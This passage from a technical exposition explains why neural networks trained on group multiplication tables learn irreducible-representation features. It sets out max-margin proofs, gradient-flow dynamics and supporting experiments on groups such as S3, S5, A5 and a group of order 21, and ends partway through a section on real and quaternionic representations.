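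Any wrong answer to "a times b" has the form c = abg for some g other than the identity. To find the average score that a neuron gives it, expand R(abg) as R(a)R(b)R(g) and average over a and b. By the orthogonality of matrix entries, all products between different irreps vanish, and each irrep contributes

(1/d²) tr(α_R β_R R(g) γ_Rᵀ)

to the average of u(a)v(b)w(abg). For the right answer, R(g) is the identity matrix.

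Next, choose weights for the wrong answers that depend only on the conjugacy class of g, and write τ_C for the weight of each wrong answer whose g lies in class C. The sum of R(g) over a class commutes with every matrix of the irrep. By Schur's lemma it is a multiple of the identity, namely |C|χ_R(C)/d times the identity matrix. The average weighted gap of the neuron is therefore

2 Σ_R K_R tr(α_R β_R γ_Rᵀ) / d², with K_R = 1 − (1/d) Σ_C τ_C |C| χ_R(C)

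The sum runs over the non-trivial irreps, because the trivial one adds the same amount to every score.

The trace satisfies a chain of inequalities. Write ‖α‖ for the square root of the sum of the squared entries of α. Then

tr(αβγᵀ) ≤ ‖αβ‖ ‖γ‖ ≤ ‖α‖ ‖β‖ ‖γ‖ ≤ ((‖α‖² + ‖β‖² + ‖γ‖²)/3)^(3/2)

If the irrep holds a share ε_R of the neuron's squared length, the last expression equals (ε_R d/(3|G|))^(3/2). The best possible weighted gap is then a constant times

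Σ_R (K_R/√d) ε_R^(3/2)

This sum has the same form as the one for modular addition, apart from a factor K_R/√d that depends on the irrep. The maximum again requires one share to equal 1, and its irrep must have the largest K_R/√d.

The conditions for equality also determine the rank of the optimal coefficients. The second inequality is an equality only if α and β have rank one and the row direction of α matches the column direction of β. Equality in the first then requires γ to be proportional to αβ, so γ has rank one too. The optimal neurons therefore have the rank-one coefficients that Wu and colleagues found in S5 networks. On S3, for example, an optimal neuron in the two-dimensional irrep has weights like those worked out earlier, with a moving arrow and a fixed direction, but without the constant 1.

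### Weights that make the irreps tie

The choice of weights τ_C now matters. If all wrong answers have equal weight, K_R is |G|/(|G| − 1) for every non-trivial irrep, so K_R/√d is largest for one-dimensional irreps. On S3 the optimal neurons would then all lie in the sign irrep, which cannot solve the task alone, so equal weights don't lead to a certificate.

A working certificate needs K_R/√d to be the same for all non-trivial irreps. Characters are orthogonal, so only one choice of class weights does this:

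τ_C = −(Σ_R d^1.5 χ_R(C)) / (Σ_R d^2.5)

with both sums over the non-trivial irreps. (Morwani and colleagues leave out the minus sign where they state this formula, although their proof uses it.) For S3, the denominator is 1 + 2^2.5 ≈ 6.66, and the weights are as follows:

| Class of g | Wrong answers | Σ d^1.5 χ(C) | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| swaps | 3 | 1·(−1) + 2.83·0 = −1 | 0.150 |
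| rotations | 2 | 1·1 + 2.83·(−1) ≈ −1.83 | 0.275 |

The weights add up to 1 and give a K_R of about 0.90 for the sign irrep and 1.27 for the two-dimensional irrep. Dividing 1.27 by √2 also gives about 0.90, so neurons in either irrep are now optimal. Compared with equal weights, they put more emphasis on the wrong answers that the sign irrep does not distinguish from the right one.

The last step is to build the network, using the earlier construction from characters with 2d³ neurons for each irrep. Each neuron is optimal because its coefficient matrices, which have a single nonzero entry, have rank one and the right alignment. The score for each answer is the sum of the non-trivial characters, each multiplied by the dimension of its irrep. By the Fourier expansion of the spike, this sum is |G| − 1 for the right answer and −1 for every wrong answer, so the wrong answers tie and the gap is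 the same for every input pair. On S3, the right answer scores 1 + 4 = 5, answers that differ by a swap score −1 + 0 = −1, and answers that differ by a rotation score 1 − 2 = −1.

### The theorem and its hypotheses

The theorem of Morwani and colleagues for groups applies to a one-hidden-layer network with squared activation, trained on the full multiplication table of a group G, under three hypotheses:

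- All irreps of G can be written with real matrices.
- The network has at least 2Σd³ neurons, where the sum runs over the non-trivial irreps.
- For every conjugacy class C other than the identity, the sum of d^1.5 χ(C) over the non-trivial irreps is negative.

The largest L₂,₃ margin is then

2 / (3√(3|G|) · Σ d^2.5)

In every network that attains the largest margin, each neuron's input and output weights lie in a single non-trivial irrep, and every non-trivial irrep appears in at least one neuron. The second claim follows from the same argument as for frequencies, because a spike has a component in every irrep.

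The third hypothesis ensures that the weights τ_C are positive, and S3 satisfies it with sums of −1 and about −1.83. The required width is 18, and the largest margin is 2/(3√18 × 6.66) ≈ 0.0236. The lookup table of spikes has a margin of about 0.0107, even with each neuron's weights in the best proportion. For addition modulo 71, the largest margin is about six times that of the lookup table. The margin can therefore be used to rank these solutions, which symmetry alone could not do.

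The proof also determines how much of the network each irrep must occupy, although this is not part of the theorem's statement. In any network with the largest margin, the share of the total s₁³ + s₂³ + ... that comes from the neurons in an irrep of dimension d is proportional to d^2.5. On S3, this share is 15% for the sign irrep and 85% for the two-dimensional one. On S5, it is 33% for the six-dimensional irrep, 21% for each five-dimensional one, 12% for each four-dimensional one and 0.4% for the sign irrep.

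These shares differ greatly from those in the main S5 network of Chughtai and colleagues, which used only the standard and sign irreps. Each neuron in that network used a single irrep, as in the theorem, but the network as a whole was far from the optimum the theorem describes. This does not contradict the theorem, because the network was a small ReLU network trained on part of the table. But it suggests that the prediction of one irrep per neuron is more robust than the prediction that every irrep appears.

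### When the class condition fails

Morwani and colleagues note that the class condition holds for the symmetric groups up to S5. It holds only narrowly for S5, where the sum for five-cycles is about −0.30. It fails for S6, where the sum for five-cycles is +11, and for A5, where the sum for permutations that make two separate swaps is about +0.79. Chughtai and colleagues had found irreps in trained networks for both S6 and A5.

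A positive sum would require a negative weight on some wrong answers, which the argument does not allow. Morwani and colleagues give a weaker result for such groups. They select some of the irreps and an equal number of classes, then solve two sets of linear equations. The first gives class weights that make the selected irreps tie, and the second gives multiples of the selected characters that make the wrong answers in the selected classes tie. The solution gives a certificate if all the weights and multiples are non-negative, no other irrep has a larger K_R/√d, and no wrong answer outside the selected classes scores higher. Every neuron in a network with the largest margin then still lies in a single irrep, but some irreps may be absent, and some wrong answers may score below the others.

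A5 is small enough to work out by hand. Of its four non-trivial irreps, select those of dimension 3, 3 and 4, together with the class of three-cycles and the two classes of five-cycles. Weights of 0.0208 on each three-cycle and 0.0244 on each five-cycle make the selected irreps tie at K_R/√d ≈ 0.521, while the five-dimensional irrep reaches only 0.484. For the scores, take twice each three-dimensional character plus the four-dimensional one:

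| abc⁻¹ | Score of c |
|---|---|
| identity | 16 |
| three-cycle | 1 |
| five-cycle | 1 |
| two separate swaps | −4 |

All the conditions hold, so no network with the largest L₂,₃ margin on A5 uses the five-dimensional irrep. One of the A5 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained did use it, but their training conditions were different.

Morwani and colleagues do not prove that a suitable selection exists for every group with real irreps. For wide enough networks, however, the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that some weighting of inputs and wrong answers is part of a certificate. Averaging this weighting over all relabellings that preserve the task makes it uniform over input pairs and constant on classes. The argument with the power 3/2 then applies as before. The class condition therefore affects which irreps appear, but not whether each neuron uses only one.

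### Trained networks compared with the theory

Morwani and colleagues trained networks on the full tables of S3, S4 and S5 with a small L₂,₃ penalty. The table sets their choices beside the values that follow from the theorem:

| Group | Neurons required | Neurons used | Training steps | Penalty | Largest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 18 | 30 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0236 |
| S4 | 126 | 200 | 50,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.0021 |
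| S5 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 75,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.00013 |

For all three groups, the margin of the trained network, with its weights rescaled to norm 1, approached the predicted maximum. At the start of training, the largest share of a weight vector's squared length that lay in any one irrep varied widely between neurons. By the end, every neuron had concentrated in a single irrep. Irreps of higher dimension had more neurons, as in the construction that uses 2d³ neurons for each irrep of dimension d.

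The loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, so Morwani and colleagues repeatedly doubled the learning rate to reach the maximum margin. They started at 0.05 and ended at 1,638.4 for S3 and S4 and at 12.8 for S5.

One experiment compared two 500-neuron networks trained for 40,000 steps on addition modulo 71, one with squared activation and an L₂,₃ penalty, the other with ReLU and an ordinary L₂ penalty. In the network with squared activation, almost 100% of the squared length of each neuron's input weights was at a single frequency. In the ReLU network, the figure was typically about 90%. Random weights would have about 12% at their strongest frequency, so the ReLU neurons were also highly specialised, though not perfectly. Both networks used the frequencies about equally often.

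He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, offer a possible reason for the missing tenth. They calculate that the gradient for a ReLU neuron at one frequency also has components at certain multiples of that frequency, which shrink roughly as the inverse square of the multiple.

The same work also supports the theorem's phase condition, φᵤ + φᵥ = φ_w, in a setting the theorem does not cover. The researchers used AdamW to train a ReLU network of 512 neurons to add modulo 23, using all pairs of inputs. Each neuron settled on one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. The network applied the same weights to both inputs, so φᵤ = φᵥ, and the condition requires the output phase to be twice the input phase. The trained neurons followed this rule closely.

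### Full tables, a special norm and global optima

The proof requires the full multiplication table because the orthogonality relations hold for averages over the whole group, and the uniform distribution q* gives every pair positive probability. Both Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues trained their networks on less than half of the table, so the theorem doesn't directly explain the features they found.

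The norm is a more serious restriction. He et al. call the L₂,₃ penalty "non-standard", and ordinary weight decay penalises squared lengths instead. With the squared activation, the two penalties give different optimisation problems. Suppose k neurons contribute equally. If their squared lengths sum to 1, their cubed lengths sum to only 1/√k, so the ordinary norm favours solutions with few neurons. Optimal neurons can then no longer be combined in any number, and the certificate no longer holds. The ordinary norm does match ReLU, but the Fourier calculation relies on the squared activation.

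As far as theorists know, training without an explicit penalty does not lead to the L₂,₃ margin either. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) study which margin different optimisers increase when training continues for a very long time. For tasks with two classes, and assuming that the direction of the weights converges, gradient descent with momentum tends towards a large margin under the ordinary norm, Adam under the norm that measures only the largest weight, and Muon under a norm built from the largest singular value of each weight matrix. For each optimiser, they prove only that the weights approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum. Such a point need not have the largest margin, or even be a local maximum.

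The result of Wei and colleagues has a similar limitation, because it describes the global minimum of the training objective but does not show that gradient descent finds it. They also prove that a noisy form of gradient descent comes arbitrarily close to the global minimum for infinitely wide networks, but only for neurons of degree two, and the squared neurons here have degree three. In the experiments on S3, S4 and S5, gradient descent got close to the optimum with the special penalty and a steeply rising learning rate.

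The margin may also grow too late in training to explain the features. He and colleagues split the training of a squared network on a general group into two stages. In the first, the directions of the weight vectors change and each neuron settles into its irrep. In the second, the directions stay fixed while the neurons' scale factors grow, which increases the margin.

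## Does gradient training reach these features?

The margin theorem describes the best network of a given norm but does not show that training finds it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) likewise points out that Fourier features can represent modular addition, but that this does not imply that gradient training must discover them.

He and colleagues close much of this gap for an idealised form of training. They prove that from almost every random start, each neuron ends up in a single irrep or conjugate pair, with rank-one coefficients. The proof covers non-abelian groups and starts from the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

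### An idealised training run

Write κ for a neuron's scale factor and M for the number of neurons. The network's score for answer c is then

score(c) = (1/M) Σ κ (u(a) + v(b))² w(c)

where the sum runs over the neurons. The training data are the full multiplication table. Each of u, v and w starts as a uniformly random vector of length 1, and training has two stages:

1. He and colleagues fix κ at the same small value for every neuron and train only u, v and w. They remove the part of the gradient that would change a vector's length, so each vector stays on its unit sphere.
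2. They freeze u, v and w and train only the scale factors.

The theory treats both stages as gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

A small κ keeps every score close to zero. No entry of a unit vector exceeds 1 in absolute value, so no score exceeds 4κ in absolute value. With κ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the network's probabilities for any two answers differ by a factor of at most e^0.08 ≈ 1.08. The network therefore stays close to uniform guessing throughout the first stage, although it may already rank the right answer first.

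The spheres also prevent an instability that He and colleagues found in their earlier paper on modular addition. In unconstrained training with the squared activation, a few neurons whose phases happen to start well aligned often grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output.

### From the loss to an energy

For one input pair, the cross-entropy loss is the logarithm of Σ exp(score(c)), summed over all answers, minus the score of the right answer. When all scores are small, the logarithm is approximately log|G| plus the average score. The loss is then

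log|G| − (score of the right answer − average score)

so training increases the average gap between the right answer and the mean of all answers. This gap is a sum over neurons, so the gradient for one neuron does not depend on the others. Training M neurons amounts to M independent runs of the same process.

Within a neuron, the terms u(a)² and v(b)² drop out, as in the margin proof. What remains is proportional to

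Ω = average over all a and b of u(a) v(b) (w(ab) − w̄)

where w̄ is the mean of w. He and colleagues call Ω the energy of the neuron.

This form of Ω does not mention irreps. They enter through the Fourier expansion of w. Since w is real, it equals its own complex conjugate, which gives

w(ab) = Σ_ρ d_ρ tr( ŵ(ρ)* ρ(b⁻¹) ρ(a⁻¹) )

where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. The average of u(a)ρ(a⁻¹) over a is û(ρ) by definition, and the average of v(b)ρ(b⁻¹) over b is v̂(ρ). Subtracting w̄ removes the trivial irrep. The energy is therefore

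Ω = Σ d_ρ tr( ŵ(ρ)* v̂(ρ) û(ρ) ), summed over the non-trivial irreps.

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that an earlier analysis, which decomposes the weights into Fourier modes, presupposes that the Fourier basis is relevant to the task. It instead identifies which statistics of the training data enter the leading terms of the gradient, and uses them to explain the selection of Fourier modes. This objection has little force against the energy argument, because the Fourier expansion is an exact change of coordinates and does not alter the path the weights follow. The irreps are useful because the energy splits into a separate term for each.

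The small-score approximation is a more serious limitation. He and colleagues prove that the squared distance between the exact and the approximate path at time t is at most

κ ( exp(Cκ√|G| t/M) − 1 )

for some constant C. A smaller κ keeps the paths close for longer, but for any fixed κ the bound eventually becomes useless. Their convergence theorem describes the approximate flow as t goes to infinity, so it applies to the true loss only while the two paths remain close.

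### The driving term and the projection term

The energy is linear in each of û, v̂ and ŵ, so its gradient with respect to one of them is a product of the other two. On the spheres, the flow for û is

rate of change of û(ρ) = (2κ|G|/M) · [ v̂(ρ)* ŵ(ρ) − |G| Ω û(ρ) ]

The equations for v̂ and ŵ have the driving terms ŵ(ρ)û(ρ)* and v̂(ρ)û(ρ) instead.

The driving term v̂*ŵ pulls û(ρ) towards the matrix that best fits the other two coefficients. The projection term keeps u at length 1. While Ω is positive, this term shrinks the coefficients of all irreps at the same relative rate, and an irrep persists only if its driving term offsets this shrinkage. The trivial irrep has no driving term, so the constant part of the weights fades. The irreps influence each other only through the single number Ω.

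These equations describe gradient ascent on Ω, restricted to the three spheres. The energy can therefore never fall during the first stage.

### Where the flow can come to rest

The spheres are bounded and Ω is a polynomial. A known theorem about such functions guarantees that the flow converges to a single critical point, a set of weights where all the rates of change are zero. He and colleagues sort the critical points into five classes:

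| Energy | Coefficients | Can a random start lead there? |
|---|---|---|
| negative | any | no, the start would need exact coincidences |
| zero | only the constant part | no, for the same reason |
| zero | some non-trivial irrep | no, it is a saddle |
| positive | several irreps, or one of higher rank | no, it is a saddle |
| positive | one irrep or conjugate pair, rank one | yes |

The first two classes require û(ρ), v̂(ρ) and ŵ(ρ) to have exactly equal sizes in every irrep at the start. The driving terms add the same amount to the squared size of all three, so only the projection term changes the differences between them, multiplying each by exp(−constant × ∫Ω dt). If a path ends at negative energy, its energy was negative all along, because energy never falls. Any initial difference would then have grown exponentially, which is impossible for vectors of fixed length.

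If a path ends at zero energy with only constant weights, the differences can never have shrunk along it. Since they are all zero at the end, they must again have been zero at the start, which has probability zero for random weights.

Addition modulo 5 gives an example of the third class. Let u be a wave of frequency 1, v a wave of frequency 2 and w a constant. No frequency appears in two of the vectors, so every driving term is zero and the flow does not move. But if v and w each gain a small component of frequency 1 with suitable phases, the energy becomes positive and keeps rising. A critical point with such an upward direction is a strict saddle.

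At positive energy, the equations force all nonzero singular values of the coefficients (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions) to be equal. If r_ρ is the rank at irrep ρ, the unit lengths then determine the energy:

Ω = |G|^(−3/2) / √(Σ d_ρ r_ρ)

For S3, this gives the following critical points:

| Irreps in the neuron | Σ d_ρ r_ρ | Energy | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 0.068 | reachable |
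| two-dimensional, rank one | 2 | 0.048 | reachable |
| sign and two-dimensional, rank one | 3 | 0.039 | saddle |
| two-dimensional, rank two | 4 | 0.034 | saddle |
| sign and two-dimensional, rank two | 5 | 0.030 | saddle |

The last row includes the neurons of the lookup table. If u, v and w are spikes at a, b and ab with their means removed, they satisfy the equilibrium equations exactly. Gradient flow could therefore stop at a memorising neuron, but such a neuron has the lowest positive energy on the list.

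The mixed states are saddles because the energy rises when a little length moves from one principal direction to another in û, v̂ and ŵ at once. The constraint fixes a weighted sum of the squares of the singular values, and the energy is the same weighted sum of their cubes, so an equal split is a minimum along this line. The power 3/2 in the margin proof favours a single frequency for the same reason.

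Gradient flow from a random starting point converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. Near such a saddle, the paths that never leave lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, so they fill no volume. Following the flow backwards from that surface gives all the starting points that end at the saddle, and these fill no volume either. He and colleagues prove this for gradient flow on curved spaces, extending a known result for discrete-step gradient descent.

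### One irrep, rank one, aligned

Only the last class in the table of critical points remains. Theorem 4.3 of He and colleagues describes it. With probability one over the random start, every neuron has a non-trivial irrep ρ such that, under the approximate flow:

- the coefficients of u, v and w vanish at every irrep except ρ and its complex conjugate;
- û(ρ), v̂(ρ) and ŵ(ρ) have rank one;
- each of the three is a positive multiple of a product of the others: ŵ of v̂û, û of v̂*ŵ, and v̂ of ŵû*.

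He and colleagues state this for every finite group, although real weights cannot have a rank-one coefficient in an irrep of quaternionic type.

The third property, which they call rotational alignment, is easier to see in terms of vectors. The three coefficients share three unit vectors p, q and r:

û = s q r*, v̂ = s p q*, ŵ = s p r*

where s is a positive number. If ρ has real matrices, the weights are, up to scale,

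u(a) = ⟨r, ρ(a)q⟩

v(b) = ⟨q, ρ(b)p⟩

w(c) = ⟨r, ρ(c)p⟩

The vector q links the two inputs. If d neurons share the same p and r, and their q vectors are d perpendicular unit vectors, the products u(a)v(b) add up to ⟨r, ρ(a)ρ(b)p⟩ = ⟨r, ρ(ab)p⟩, which is w evaluated at the right answer. Aligned neurons can together carry out a matrix multiplication, though each uses only a rank-one part of the irrep.

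The neurons that Wu and colleagues found in S5 networks also have this form. Their shared vector x corresponds to q, and the two minus signs in their formulas cancel. Wu and colleagues reverse-engineered trained ReLU networks, so the agreement is good evidence that the alignment is not an artefact of the squared activation.

For an abelian group, the coefficients are complex numbers. The rank condition is then empty, and the first alignment relation becomes

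phase of ŵ = phase of û + phase of v̂

The other two relations are the same equation rearranged, but for matrices all three are needed because the order of multiplication matters. On Zₙ, the result is a neuron with three cosines of the same frequency and φ_w = φᵤ + φᵥ, which is exactly the form the margin theorem requires. He and colleagues checked the phase relation in a network of 1,024 neurons trained on Z₃ ⊕ Z₅, whose elements are pairs of numbers, the first added modulo 3 and the second modulo 5. The output phases closely matched the sums of the input phases.

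### How quickly the phases align

The earlier paper by He and colleagues follows the alignment in detail for addition modulo p. Its networks use the same weights for both inputs, so alignment means φ_w = 2φᵤ. Let α be the amplitude of the input wave, β that of the output wave, and D = 2φᵤ − φ_w the misalignment. For a neuron that starts with a single frequency, small weights and no sphere constraint,

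- α grows at the rate 2pαβ cos D;
- β grows at the rate pα² cos D;
- D changes at the rate −p(4β + α²/β) sin D.

(He and colleagues print a minus sign inside the last bracket, which is inconsistent with their other equations.)

Both D = 0 and D = 180° are stationary, but any small departure from 180° grows until D reaches zero. The equations also keep α²β sin D constant, so the misalignment must fall as the weights grow. If α and β start equal, sin D falls by a factor of R(2R² − 1) when β grows by a factor of R, so a 3.7-fold growth in β is enough to reduce sin D a hundredfold. The phases therefore lock while the weights are still small, as the small-score approximation requires.

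With the weights on spheres, the amplitudes of a single-irrep neuron cannot change, and D falls at a rate proportional to sin D. In Theorem 5.3, He and colleagues prove for abelian groups of odd order that cos D reaches 1 − ε within a time of order

M/(κ√|G|) · log( (2/ε) · (1 − cos D₀)/(1 + cos D₀) )

where D₀ is the initial misalignment. For ε = 0.01, the logarithm is 5.3 if D₀ is 90° and 10.2 if it is 170°, so even a badly misaligned neuron needs only about twice as long.

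The factor M/(κ√|G|) is also the time scale in the bound on the small-score approximation, so for any fixed ε and D₀, a small enough κ keeps the approximation valid until the phases align. This result assumes a neuron that starts with only one irrep. A neuron that starts with all of them also goes through a competition between irreps, which the theorem treats separately.

### The second stage needs the right ranking

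At the end of the first stage, each neuron has its final features, but the loss has barely changed. Suppose all neurons share one scale factor κ in the second stage. The scores are then κ times a fixed function of a, b and c. If this function ranks the right answer first for every input pair, increasing κ widens the gap between the right answer's score and the others, and the loss goes to zero. If it ranks a wrong answer first for some pair, no value of κ can correct the mistake.

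Theorem 4.5 of He and colleagues assumes that the average over infinitely many neurons has the right ranking. Under that assumption, a network with at least on the order of log(|G|³/δ) neurons succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ. The scale factor κ grows at least in proportion to log(1 + |G|(|G| − 1)t). The growth is logarithmic because the gradient shrinks exponentially as κ increases. The total loss falls below ε in a time of order |G|/ε.

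Single-irrep neurons do not guarantee the right ranking. If every neuron on S5 learned the sign irrep, each would satisfy Theorem 4.3, but the network could not solve the task. In Theorem 5.1, He and colleagues prove the ranking condition for abelian groups of odd order, which are the abelian groups where no non-trivial irrep equals its own conjugate. For non-abelian groups, they only observed that the condition held in an experiment.

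### The averaged score, with its extra peaks

Theorem 5.1 again assumes that both inputs share their weights. It shows that the neurons spread evenly over the non-trivial irreps and that their phases are uniform around the circle. The averaged score of answer c is then, up to a positive factor and a constant,

2·[c = ab] + [c = a²] + [c = b²]

where a bracket is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues call this a "flawed indicator", because it has extra peaks at a² and b².

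For addition modulo p, take a neuron with frequency k and write ω = 2πk/p. Its contribution is

(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))² cos(ωc + 2φ)

After expanding the square and averaging over the phase φ, three terms survive:

½ cos ω(a + b − c) + ¼ cos ω(2a − c) + ¼ cos ω(2b − c)

The first comes from the useful product of the two inputs, and the others come from the squares. Take p = 5, a = 1 and b = 3. The right answer is 4, and the extra peaks are at 2a = 2 and 2b = 6, which is 1 modulo 5:

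| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| k = 2 | −0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.53 | 0.65 |
| sum | −0.50 | 0.125 | 0.125 | −0.50 | 0.75 |

The right answer wins by 0.625. If a = b, all three peaks fall on the right answer and the gap grows to 2.5.

Two different elements can have the same square only if the group has even order. In Z₆, for example, doubling 1 and doubling 4 both give 2. If the formula applied there, the two extra peaks for inputs 1 and 4 would both fall on 2, and that wrong answer would tie with the right answer, 5.

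The spread over frequencies and phases is essential to the cancellation. For addition modulo 23, He and colleagues built idealised networks of 128 neurons with equal weight sizes and varied only the spread:

| Frequencies | Range of phases | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| one | full circle | 1.64 |
| four | full circle | 0.029 |
| all 11 | full circle | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| all 11 | one fifth of the circle | 4.82 |

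The last value is worse than uniform guessing, which gives 3.14.

The extra peaks come from sharing the input weights. He et al. give the same formula for separate weights, but the two extra terms also average to zero if φᵤ and φᵥ are independent and uniform, as the team observed on Z₃ ⊕ Z₅. The modulo-5 network would then assign 1 to the right answer and −0.25 to every wrong answer.

A similar calculation suggests why the ranking is also right for non-abelian groups with separate input weights. Suppose the irreps have real matrices. Rotating p, q and r independently does not change the energy, and the random start has no preferred direction, so over many neurons the three vectors point in all directions independently. Reversing p changes the sign of v and w but not of u, so the terms u(a)²w(c) average to zero. The same argument with r shows that the terms v(b)²w(c) also average to zero.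 The average of u(a)v(b)w(c) is a positive multiple of χ_ρ(abc⁻¹), the score that Chughtai and colleagues had proposed. The right answer then ranks first, provided that for every non-identity element, some neurons learn an irrep that distinguishes it from the identity.

### An experiment on a group of order 21

He and colleagues tested the theory on C₇ ⋊ C₃, a group with 21 elements. Two elements x and y generate it, with x⁷ = y³ = e and yxy⁻¹ = x². Every element has the form xⁱyʲ, and the product rule is

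(xⁱyʲ)(xᵏyˡ) = xᵐyⁿ, with m = i + 2ʲk modulo 7 and n = j + l modulo 3

For example, yx = x²y, so the order of the factors matters. The group has three irreps of dimension 1 and two of dimension 3, and the squares of these dimensions sum to the group's size: 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 9 = 21. The two three-dimensional irreps are complex conjugates but are not equivalent. None of the seven groups that Chughtai and colleagues studied has an irrep like this, so the experiment covers a case missing from the earlier evidence.

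He and colleagues trained 512 neurons with κ = 0.01, for 10,000 steps in the first stage and 50,000 in the second. The Fourier coefficients of the neurons they plotted were almost entirely in one irrep and its conjugate. To measure rank, they divided the second-largest singular value of each surviving coefficient by the largest. This ratio fell from near 1 to near 0. The cosine similarity between the two sides of each alignment relation rose to 1.

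The network classified all 441 products correctly. During the first stage, the average loss stayed at about log 21 ≈ 3.04, the value for uniform guessing, and it fell towards zero only when the scale factors began to grow. This happened whether the neurons shared one scale factor or each had its own, though convergence was slightly faster with separate factors.

The experiment uses the same two stages, spheres and squared activation as the theory, so it tests the proof's idealisations, such as infinitely small steps and the small-score approximation. It does not test whether ordinary training behaves the same way.

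### How the assumptions differ from those of the margin argument

The two arguments have a common core. For small weights, He and colleagues point out, minimising the cross-entropy loss is the same as maximising the average margin, the quantity that Morwani and colleagues use in their proof. The remaining assumptions differ considerably:

| | Margin argument | Gradient-flow argument |
|---|---|---|
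| Irreps | must have real matrices | any, with an exception for rank one |
| Constraint | L₂,₃ norm of the whole network | length of each weight vector |
| Weights on wrong answers | chosen so that irreps tie | equal |
| Solutions covered | every global optimum | the limit from almost every random start |
| Phase of training | the end, with large scores | the beginning, with small scores |
| Does every irrep appear? | yes, under the class condition | proved only for abelian groups of odd order |

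With equal weights on wrong answers, only sign-irrep neurons are optimal for S3, which rules out a margin certificate. But gradient flow moves each neuron uphill in energy from its own starting point, and it can stop at a rank-one point in the two-dimensional irrep even though the energy there is lower than at the sign-irrep optimum. The gradient-flow argument therefore doesn't need special weights to make the irreps tie.

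For addition modulo an odd prime, the two arguments can lead to the same network. If the two inputs have separate weights, the phases are uniform and all frequencies are equally common, then every neuron has the optimal form, all wrong answers get the same score, and the correct answer beats them by the same amount for every input pair. The averaged network then has the largest possible L₂,₃ margin. For a non-abelian group, this would also require the right proportion of neurons in each irrep, which the gradient flow does not enforce.

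Ordinary training does not freeze the scale factors while the features form, and it rarely uses a squared activation. A test by He and colleagues gives evidence that the square is a fair substitute for ReLU. They trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced the activation without changing the weights. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square, the fourth power or the exponential, but fell to about 4%, the level of chance, with the identity or the cube, which have no even part.

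## What changes when the representations are not real?

The margin theorem for groups assumes that every irrep can be written with real matrices. This excludes Q8 and, more surprisingly, every cyclic group with more than two elements, since these cyclic groups have irreps with non-real values such as e^(2πi/3). The gradient-flow theorem has no such restriction, but its rank-one conclusion fails for some of the groups it is meant to cover. Because network weights are real numbers, both results depend on how an irrep relates to its complex conjugate.

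### The three types and the indicator

Conjugating every entry of the matrices ρ(g) gives another irrep, ρ̄. If ρ and ρ̄ are not equivalent, ρ has complex type. If they are equivalent, ρ has real type when some change of basis makes all its matrices real, and quaternionic type when none does. The Frobenius–Schur indicator distinguishes the three:

ν(ρ) = (1/|G|) Σ_g χ(g²)

It equals 1 for real type, 0 for complex type and −1 for quaternionic type. Computing it requires only the character and the square of each element:

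| Irrep | Squares | Indicator |
|---|---|---|
| S3, two-dimensional | the identity and three swaps square to e, two rotations square to rotations | (4·2 + 2·(−1))/6 = 1 |
| Z₃, with χ(m) = ω^m and ω = e^(2πi/3) | 0, 1, 2 double to 0, 2, 1 | (1 + ω² + ω)/3 = 0 |
| Q8, two-dimensional | ±1 square to 1, the other six elements square to −1 | (2·2 + 6·(−2))/8 = −1 |

The indicator ν is the number of independent symmetric bilinear forms B(x, y) that the group leaves unchanged, minus the number of antisymmetric ones. This is because the trace of g on symmetric forms minus its trace on antisymmetric forms is χ(g²), up to conjugation. By Schur's lemma, there is at most one invariant form up to scale, and there is one exactly when ρ is equivalent to ρ̄. So ν is 1 if the form is symmetric (real type), −1 if it is antisymmetric (quaternionic type), and 0 if there is no invariant form.

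The character table alone does not determine the type, because it does not record how elements square. The symmetry group of a square has the same character table as Q8, but six of the eight elements in the square's group square to the identity, so its two-dimensional irrep has indicator (6·2 + 2·(−2))/8 = 1. The dihedral and dicyclic groups of order 104 differ in the same way.

In a group of odd order, every non-trivial irrep has complex type. Squaring only reorders the elements of such a group, because g = (g²)^((|G|+1)/2). The average of χ(g²) therefore equals the average of χ(g), which is zero for a non-trivial irrep.

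### Real irreps and Schur's lemma over the reals

A real irrep is a representation by real matrices that preserve no real subspace except zero and the whole space. A complex irrep ρ of dimension d gives a real irrep of dimension d if it has real type, and of dimension 2d if it has complex or quaternionic type. Over the complex numbers, the 2d-dimensional real irrep splits into ρ and its conjugate ρ̄ for complex type, and into two copies of ρ for quaternionic type.

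Schur's lemma holds only in part over the reals. A nonzero map that commutes with a real irrep is still invertible, but it may not be a multiple of the identity, because the proof of that part needs an eigenvalue and a real matrix may have no real eigenvalue. Since every nonzero commuting map is invertible, the commuting maps form an algebra in which one can divide by any nonzero element. By a theorem of Frobenius, this algebra must be equivalent to the real numbers, the complex numbers or the quaternions.

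The only linear maps that commute with the two-dimensional irrep of S₃ are multiples of the identity. The two-dimensional real irrep of Z₃ rotates the plane by multiples of 120°, so it commutes with every rotation combined with a scaling. Each of these maps is specified by two numbers, an angle and a scale factor, and they multiply like complex numbers.

Q8 acts by left multiplication on the quaternions x₀ + x₁i + x₂j + x₃k, which form a four-dimensional real space. Right multiplication by any fixed quaternion h commutes with this action, because (gx)h = g(xh). The commuting maps therefore have four free real parameters.

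These extra maps make the matrix entries depend on one another. As with every rotation representation of a cyclic group, the four entries for Z₃ span only two dimensions. In the irrep of Q8, left multiplication by x₀ + x₁i + x₂j + x₃k has the matrix

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | −x₁ | −x₂ | −x₃ |
| x₁ | x₀ | −x₃ | x₂ |
| x₂ | x₃ | x₀ | −x₁ |
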